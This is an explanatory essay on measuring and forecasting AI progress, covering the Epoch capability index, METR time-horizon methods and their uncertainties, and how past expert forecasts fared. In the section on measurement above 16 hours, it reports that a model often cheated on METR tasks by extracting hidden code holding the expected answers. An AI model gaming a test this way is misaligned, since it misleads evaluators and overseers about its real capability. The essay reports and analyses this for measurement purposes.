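Ho and colleagues say that their scale inherits the limitations of the tests behind it, which include SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. Both turned out to have many faulty problems. The basic formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model scores 100%. If faults limit a perfect model to 84% on a test with a slope of 0.21, no model can be rated more than 8 points above the test's difficulty based on its score on that test.

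Most models score close to zero on newly released benchmarks. The curve is almost flat near zero, so the method can't distinguish a very hard test from an extremely hard one. Ho and colleagues think it overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

Training on the test has the opposite effect, making models look more capable than they are. A comparison of nine recent benchmarks for which AI companies had published scores with ten for which they hadn't found that models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to two to three months of progress. A difference that size could easily arise by chance. This is reassuring, but the comparison would miss any training that raised scores on both groups equally, such as practice on easily graded tasks in general.

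Leaving out benchmarks at random seems to have little effect on the estimated rate of progress. When Ho and colleagues did this 100 times, the rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases, with a median of 0.54. But this test can't reveal a bias that nearly all the benchmarks share, such as having too many short, easily graded tasks.

Companies may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI limits this by running some benchmarks itself and by collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which report good and bad results alike. But when Ho and colleagues found several results for one model under different settings, they used the highest. Companies have improved their harnesses and let models work for longer, and the index probably counts some of the resulting gain as model capability. Using the highest score makes sense for measuring what the best available system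 can do, but it overstates how much the models themselves have improved.

### How thin the links are

GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra have few tests in common, because developers stop running benchmarks once they saturate. The gap between their index scores is therefore estimated through a chain of models in between, and the errors in each link accumulate. If each of four links has an independent error of 2 points, the gap has an error of about 4 points.

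Forecasters who want to predict capability from training computing power have very little public data linking the two. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, audits the public record for 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven have both an estimate of training computing power and a METR time horizon. Companies keep the computing power of most closed models secret, and none of the 35 open models in the sample has a time horizon.

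The same shortage affects Ho and colleagues' attempt to explain the trend. They estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. But the estimate relies on three families of Meta's Llama models with four models in each, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold one.

Costa also looked at what happens when a harder test replaces an old one, using six systems that had taken both MMLU and its successor, MMLU-Pro. The question is whether the new test keeps the same distances between models. A slope of 1 means that it does, and a slope of 2 means that models are twice as far apart on the new test. The answer depends on how one measures distance:

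| Scale for the scores | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Log-odds, as in the ECI | 0.98 |
| Probit, a similar S-shaped scale | 1.04 |
| Percentage points | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.98 |

The two tests fit together well on the index's own scale, which is mild evidence in the index's favour. The result also suggests that joining raw percentages from two tests into one curve can mislead. But Costa calculates that a comparison of only six systems would reliably detect a slope error only if it were about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% error would take about 23 systems. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and more answer options, so the two tests may not measure quite the same thing.

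Costa didn't test the ECI itself, which rests on far more than six overlapping results. It would still benefit from his remedy, which is for developers to keep running a fixed group of models, chosen from across the range of ability, on every new version of a test. Epoch AI has instead improved how it reports uncertainty. According to its *Our latest work*, it moved the index in November 2026 to a Bayesian model, which calculates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope at once. Those ranges account for noise and missing scores, but not for contamination or a bias shared by all the benchmarks.

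### Human groups on the same scale

Even a perfect index would measure only how fast AI improves. To predict when AI will reach human level, a forecaster also needs to know what score counts as human level, and the index has no such score.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add one. It collected published human baselines and entered groups of people into Ho and colleagues' data as if they were AI models. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab then compared the results with the dates at which leading models reached each level:

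| Group | Capability | When leading models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet when the lab published |
| Top performers | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The groups rank in a sensible order only because the lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above domain experts. This happened because the scale measures how hard a benchmark is for AI, and researchers have mostly given ordinary people common-sense tests that are hard for AI but easy for them. On one test of predicting how objects in a picture will move, three volunteers scored 100%. Experts have mostly taken hard science exams, on which they score lower.

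The lab tried to fix this by adding estimates of how each group would have done on the tests it hadn't taken. Most of the expert groups then ranked above average humans again, although average humans still ranked too high. The underlying problem is that the tests' order of difficulty is different for people and AI. A single scale can't represent both orders, so the lab plans a version with several axes.

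The human data are also sparse, with two to four scores for most groups. The top-performer line is based on two people: a leading player of a geography game who scored 90% on GeoBench, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist who scored 90% on MATH. The mathematician's score covers all levels of MATH, but the lab compares it with AI scores on only the hardest level. The figure for skilled generalists includes a score of 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing.

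Small changes in such scores change the forecast a lot. On a test with a slope of 1, a person who scores 95% instead of 90% ranks 0.75 units higher, which is 1.4 years of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.55 units a year. The forecast also depends on the rate chosen. The lab put GPT-5, the strongest model in its data, at 2.81, which is 1.72 units below the top performers. At 0.55 units a year from GPT-5's release, AI would reach their level in autumn 2028, and at the faster rate since April 2024, in early 2028. The lab's extrapolation gives October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, which is too narrow for a line based on two people.

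A commenter on the lab's post objected that AI can't have passed average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts, because all three are still employable. The lab replied that real experts had taken these tests and done worse than leading models, and that its claim covers only technical and scientific questions with definite answers. The claim is fair within those limits, but it is little help in predicting when AI will match experts at their work. In 2025, when models passed domain experts on this scale, AI agents still failed almost every project in the Remote Labor Index.

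## Task length as a measure, and the date it gives

An hour of work is easier to understand than a point on a capability index the reader doesn't know. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a scale based on working time, which METR has since used to rate new models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

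### How METR calculates a horizon

The calculation has four steps:

1. METR collects tasks of very different lengths. The first set had 170, from picking out a certain kind of file (3 seconds for a person) to making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours).
2. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cyber-security and have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
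3. Each model tries each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the logarithm of human time, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time people need, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks β averaged roughly 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). With that value, a model with a two-hour horizon should do about this well:

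| Time people need | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

METR uses the same S-curve as the capability index, with one change. Ho and colleagues estimate a test's difficulty from the scores of AI models, while METR sets each task's difficulty beforehand from the time people took to complete it. Human performance therefore provides the unit of difficulty instead of a score to beat. The scale has no line marking human level, and it has no maximum of 100% because a task can always be longer.

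The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though many people misread it as the time an AI can work by itself. An AI usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person does. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI has a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

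### The series and its doubling times

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again:

| Model | Release | Horizon on the first task set | Horizon on the larger set (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min (32 to 106) |
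| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min (170 to 729) |

How fast the horizon doubles depends on which years and which tasks go into the estimate:

| Models included | Doubling time, first set | Doubling time, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
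| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time is longer over the long series because it includes the years before 2024, when horizons grew more slowly. The two 196-day figures match partly because METR reused its old values for the three earliest models. The writer Dror Poleg reports that by September 2026, METR's results file listed doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

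The two sets give different estimates mostly because their tasks differ. The larger set lowered the estimated horizon for GPT-4 by 35% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. For the same models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 5.6 months on the first set and every 4.9 months on the larger one. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

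Part of the time-horizon scale may also be too easy to cross. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models crossed the easy part between early 2023 and early 2025, so a trend fitted to those years probably gives too early a date for AI to complete long tasks.

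That can't explain all of the recent speed, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch, and the horizon still doubled about every 3.7 months from there to Claude Opus 4.5.

### How firm a single horizon is

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every model's success rate seem to fall too gradually as tasks got longer. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake had exaggerated the horizons of recent models. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

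METR (2026) then tested other reasonable ways of analysing the same data. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time, changed a lot:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
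| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min |

Counterintuitively, a model can get a shorter horizon by doing better on easy tasks. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that take people a few minutes, and those failures flatten the curve. Without them, the curve would be steeper and reach 50% at a shorter task length. Because there are few long tasks to constrain the curve, a handful of failures on trivial tasks can add hours to the estimate.

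The drop to about seven hours on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine.

Uncertainty of this size is tolerable in a forecast. The longest estimate in the table is 2.2 times the shortest, and a horizon that doubles every four months grows by that factor in less than five months.

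### Measurement above 16 hours

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks did not give reliable measurements above that length. None of the tasks took people more than 30 hours, so the time horizon can saturate too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated.

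In June, the tasks could give only a very rough horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

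METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about a year and a half of progress if task length doubles every four months, and more than two and a half years if it doubles every seven. Treating cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Treating it as success makes AI look much closer to doing long projects than the evidence supports.

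Longer tasks take a lot of work to make. A reply to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* estimates that the existing, incomplete set of human completion times took several researcher-years of work. It also points out that most work that takes people 16 hours or more isn't fully self-contained, so an isolated 100-hour task may be a poor model of a real one.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were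 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Whose hours they are

Measuring human time instead of human scores leaves the same questions about who took the test. METR's first set drew on more than 800 timed attempts, but of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks, METR used only the 286 that succeeded. In the enlarged set, people had been timed on 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and researchers estimated the times for the rest.

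These estimates can be far off. METR calculates that 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length, and that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to have been overestimated by chance, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Ignoring failed attempts may instead make recorded lengths too short and AI look further behind than it is. Someone who fails after six hours shows that the task can take longer than that, but their time isn't counted.

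The number of tasks matters as much as the number of people. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that decided most of the 2025 results. Their topics were public, so a company could improve its models' measured horizon by training on similar work, even by accident. Replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors explains that they made roughly the minimum number of tasks needed for acceptable error bars, because good tasks are so costly. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also criticises the human sample as very small and biased towards METR's peers.

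Kwa and colleagues also calculated a human horizon, using the same method as for the models. It was about an hour and a half, although one would expect around eight hours, the longest they paid people to spend on a task. The researchers think their result is artificially low, because the pay scheme rewarded people for making a quick guess or giving up and moving on to an easier task. Taken literally, the result would mean that o3 had overtaken skilled professionals in April 2025.

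*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* examines how much it would matter if the human results were better. Its author thinks Claude had roughly caught up with the people METR timed. But if people with better incentives could do twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would keep up with them only on tasks of up to about 36 minutes. The estimated date for matching people would change much less, from early to late 2026.

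#### Newcomers and maintainers

The people METR timed were new to each task, as the models were. To see what difference this makes, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own code. The maintainers, who knew the code, were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

The models did about as well on these problems as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times did. A horizon of 16 hours therefore describes work that takes a newcomer 16 hours but might take an experienced colleague only one to three. This may also help explain why programmers in METR's trial, who knew their projects well, gained so little from AI in early 2025. An employer who reads the horizon as the hours existing staff would need will expect AI to replace them too soon. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long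 as existing staff and the horizon doubles every four months, the employer's forecast will be 9 to 17 months too early.

### Work other than software

In July 2025, METR applied the method to nine other benchmarks. Horizons on science questions, contest mathematics and competitive programming were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months, much like those on METR's own tasks. On tests of operating a computer by sight, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

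If horizons double every four months, a horizon 50 times shorter is 23 months behind, which fits METR's description of computer use as about two years behind. The lag may come from poor tools rather than poor reasoning, since the OSWorld paper attributes 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. People take a median of about 112 seconds to do an OSWorld task, according to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, but the best systems still failed more than half of the tasks when that essay appeared.

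The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. A forecaster who applied the rate of progress in programming to driving would overestimate how quickly driving software improves. METR also notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in America, depend mainly on skills that hardly appear in any of these benchmarks.

The method fails altogether for work where longer tasks aren't harder for AI. Models answer questions about long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones. On a set of freelance programming jobs, o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. METR recommends reporting a plain percentage in such cases.

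Even within software, real work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions, automatic marking and no other people involved. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness and found that models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. If the same pattern holds for real projects, models' time horizon on those projects is shorter today than the one METR measured, but the growth of METR's measure is still informative.

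The investor and writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes even the growth trend, using figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Such figures are better evidence about real work than a fixed test is, but their trend is harder to interpret. Staff may hand over harder jobs as the models improve, which would hold down the measured horizon.

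### Marcus's critique

Soon after o3's result appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the chart in *The latest AI scaling graph*. They praise the care that went into the tasks but object to the vertical axis, which they think "simply doesn't make much sense".

How long a task takes a person depends on many things that have little to do with how hard it is for a machine. For example, the time needed to count the words in a passage depends on its length, and the time needed to answer a question depends on how well the person knows the subject. Marcus and Davis argue that one could assemble two sets of tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and have GPT-4 succeed half the time on each. GPT-4's four minutes would then reflect only METR's choice of tasks. Marcus and Davis also ask where songwriting would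 go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for years.

They add that the chart can't show which tasks AI will master or when. It also covers only software, for which companies have probably created a lot of extra training data.

METR accepts much of this. It says on its website that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do everything a person can do in two hours, and that horizons across all valuable work probably vary by several orders of magnitude. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but he defends the slope of the long-term trend.

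How long a task takes humans predicted its difficulty for models fairly well on METR's tasks, explaining 83% of the variation in the models' average success. Task length is therefore a meaningful measure on those tasks, but the results could still differ with a different set. For example, METR's change of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half.

Even a large error in one of the measured horizons would change the slope relatively little, because the total growth is so large. From two seconds in February 2019 to 16 hours in April 2026, the horizon doubled almost 15 times, or once every 5.8 months. If one of those two values were wrong by a factor of ten, the doubling time would still be between 4.7 and 7.5 months. Marcus and Davis are right that nobody should read a horizon as a fact about work in general, but the chart does support predictions about more tasks of the kind METR uses,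 so they go too far in concluding that it can't support any.

### Choosing the human mark

To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster must decide which task length counts as human-level AI. Kwa and colleagues chose one work-month, or 167 hours. They cite an argument that an AI which outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would be better than people at writing large applications and making scientific discoveries. Their other reason is that new employees begin to be useful after about a month, once they know how their employer works. Neither reason comes from the trend, and another forecaster could defend a work-year equally well.

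The time until the horizon reaches a mark is

months = doubling time × log₂(mark / current horizon)

The table starts from 16 hours in April 2026, the date of the latest model in METR's series. It treats 16 hours as an exact value, although METR gives it as a lower bound.

| Mark | Doublings needed | One doubling every 4 months | One doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months (June 2027) | 24 months (April 2028) |
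| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months (August 2028) | 49 months (May 2030) |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 34 months (February 2029) | 60 months (April 2031) |

Raising the threshold from one work-month to three work-years delays the forecast date by 21 months at the faster rate and by three years at the slower one. If the true starting horizon was 32 hours, every date is one doubling time earlier.

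Recent results favour the faster rate. A METR researcher writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours or more by that spring.

#### How reliable the AI has to be

Few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time, so the threshold should include a success rate as well as a task length. In 2025, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 12-hour 50% horizon. If that tenfold difference persists, requiring 80% success instead of 50% would delay each date by about 13 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one.

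Even the 80% figures may be too high. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* analyses the same results with a model in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. It concludes that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold, because the published figures apply to a task of typical difficulty rather than to the mix of easy and hard tasks an AI would meet.

Some jobs need 98% reliability or more. METR can't measure a 99% horizon because that would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

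#### Whether doublings get faster

The table also holds only if every doubling takes the same time. Some forecasters expect doublings to speed up, because an AI that could do any task a person can would have no limit on task length. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches three work-years in 24 months instead of 34, and becomes infinite within 40. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer, reaching three work-years takes 50 months.

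The data can't yet settle which is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four growth curves fit the past results equally well. The horizon is projected to reach 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 under steady doubling, and between July 2028 and March 2032 under one form of accelerating growth.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI timelines, uses horizon growth to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can take over the programming at an AI company. METR's January note reports that changing the parameter for how quickly doublings speed up can move this date anywhere from 2028 to 2050. The required horizon matters less if the doubling time stays constant. Lowering the required horizon from three work-years to one would bring the date forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months, and by 11 months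 if it doubles every seven.

Nobody has yet defined what a time horizon of several years would mean. METR's original tasks are all self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve colleagues. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project alone. A METR author writes that there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks that involve working with a person over time.

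## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

The founders of AI research also measured machines against people, and many of the dates they gave were too early. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such forecasts to their original sources, suggests that chess encouraged optimism about AI in general because some researchers believed that understanding great chess play would mean understanding the core of human thought. That belief would have been wrong even if Simon's date had been right, because Deep Blue could do little except play chess when it beat Kasparov in 1997.

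In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected computers with the intelligence of an adult human. About 27% expected them within 20 years and another 32% within 20 to 50 years, so a majority wrongly expected them by 2022. But Muehlhauser says people exaggerate the hype of that period. The most extreme forecast they quote comes from a 1970 magazine article that quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky said the reporter had made it up.

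Since 2021, forecasters have more often expected too little of AI than too much, at least on benchmarks.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. The participants, recruited through the forecasting platform Hypermind, gave a range of possible scores with probabilities. Their first forecasts came due in June 2022:

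| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising pictures altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the range that the forecasters had considered 90% likely.

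The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise faster over time rather than in a straight line, from 6.9% in 2021 to 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% in the following four years. That is a steady gain of about 0.7 units a year on the ability scale that underlies an S-curve. But Google's Minerva, whose result came out on the day the forecasts were due, gained 2.6 units in less than a year. Over the next 12 months the record rose to 69.6%, a gain of 0.8 units, which is close to the forecast pace. Knowing the shape of the curve didn't help the forecasters foresee Minerva's jump, which accounted for nearly all of their error.

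Steinhardt had thought the forecast of 52% by 2025 was surprisingly high, partly because most people would score below 50%. This is one of the few known cases where a comparison with humans influenced someone's expectations, and the comparison made a high machine score seem further away than it was.

Forecasts for June 2023 were better. In *AI Forecasting* (2023), Steinhardt reports that both results fell near the middle of the range he had published a year earlier, and that the crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated the MMLU score, which was 86.4%. Their median forecast was about 72.5% when Steinhardt checked it in July 2022, although he calculated that combining two existing methods would already give about 74%.

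Steinhardt listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimated how many points each might add. Most of these sources contributed, though he had forgotten that larger models also train on more data. Two good forecasts are too few to show that the method is reliable, but it lets a forecaster see which assumption was wrong.

### Experts, superforecasters and simple trends

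In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

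| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Faster progress in language models would raise all four results, so they are weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be. But the forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

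Across all 38 tournament questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. This fits an older finding, cited in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), that experts on politics predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

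However, most of the 38 questions were about topics other than AI scores, such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy. The simple rules did well partly because many of the quantities changed slowly. On MATH, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate. The tournament's results support checking a forecast against the trend, but they don't show how well trends predict AI progress.

### Better forecasts for 2025

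For 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
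| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cyber-security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

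Forecasters were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, SWE-bench Verified. Some of those who guessed too high had reasoned that scores rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve and would soon approach 90%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions explained why the score fell short of the forecast, but OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found enough faulty questions to be a possible explanation.

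RE-Bench is the most useful case for judging comparisons between AI and human performance. A score of 1 represents a solution by human experts, and forecasters correctly predicted that AI would pass that score within a year. But Epoch AI warns that this doesn't mean AI can do an AI researcher's job, because the benchmark's tasks are much tidier than real research. Someone who predicted the score correctly could therefore still have overestimated AI's ability to do research.

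Forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Someone can predict fast progress on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to be decades away if they think the scores show little about how well AI can do the rest of human work. Accurate benchmark forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's date for human-level AI is right.

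#### One test with 15 problems

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, economists and superforecasters every month. In late 2025 it asked them about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

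A reader pointed out that this apparent five-year error came from a set of only 15 problems. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, made up of those three and two new ones.

The forecast was about the best score any model would get, and luck can raise that score considerably on such a small test. A model that can solve 20% of such problems has a 16% chance of getting at least five out of 15. If six equally good models each took a different set of 15, there would be a 66% chance that at least one would get five or more. The experts probably underestimated progress, but this result greatly exaggerates their error.

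The panel's later forecasts also look cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time to grow from 1.5 hours in spring 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling roughly every six months. But the median expert gave only a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, and going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only 1.2 more doublings. The two answers imply that doublings will soon take more than two years, compared with four to seven months in METR's data. Each median comes from a separate question, so no single expert necessarily holds both views, and neither forecast can be checked yet.

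### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. In 2023 Alexander graded their median answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that they had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Their prediction for the essay was 2023, which was exactly right.

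Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, and those forecasts look much less accurate. AI reached nine milestones earlier than the researchers expected and none later. It had already reached three of the nine before they answered, including beating top poker players, which it did in 2019 and they predicted for 2027. ChatGPT reached another five about three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

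When Alexander graded the 2022 survey in 2023, no milestone could yet have been late, because the earliest median date was 2024. The score of nine early and none late is therefore weaker evidence than the surprises from ChatGPT that researchers had misjudged the state of their field.

Alexander suggests that people choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable and give much the same one whenever they are asked. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if the waiting time had stayed the same. The dates for a few milestones moved much earlier. In 2016 researchers expected AI to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 2066, but in 2022 they expected it in 2037. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes a forecaster's January 2026 prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into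 such a journal that year. A few months later the forecaster decided that the prediction had failed, but found the outcome ambiguous after looking more closely.

#### Two wordings, decades apart

The surveys also asked about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" means that for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Alexander gives the 2016 medians. The 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the one before it provide the later figures, which Sarma and colleagues summarise:

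| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date forecast for full automation of occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. The question about full automation came after questions about particular jobs, and thinking about a whole job brings to mind parts of it that a list of tasks leaves out. This explains the later date better than Sarma and colleagues' explanation that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, because the definition of full automation only requires that people could build them.

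Between the last two surveys, conducted a year apart, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. That is a large change, but it is much smaller than the gap between the dates produced by the two wordings. Quoting only one of those dates can make the same researchers seem to expect human-level AI either within a working lifetime or not for generations.

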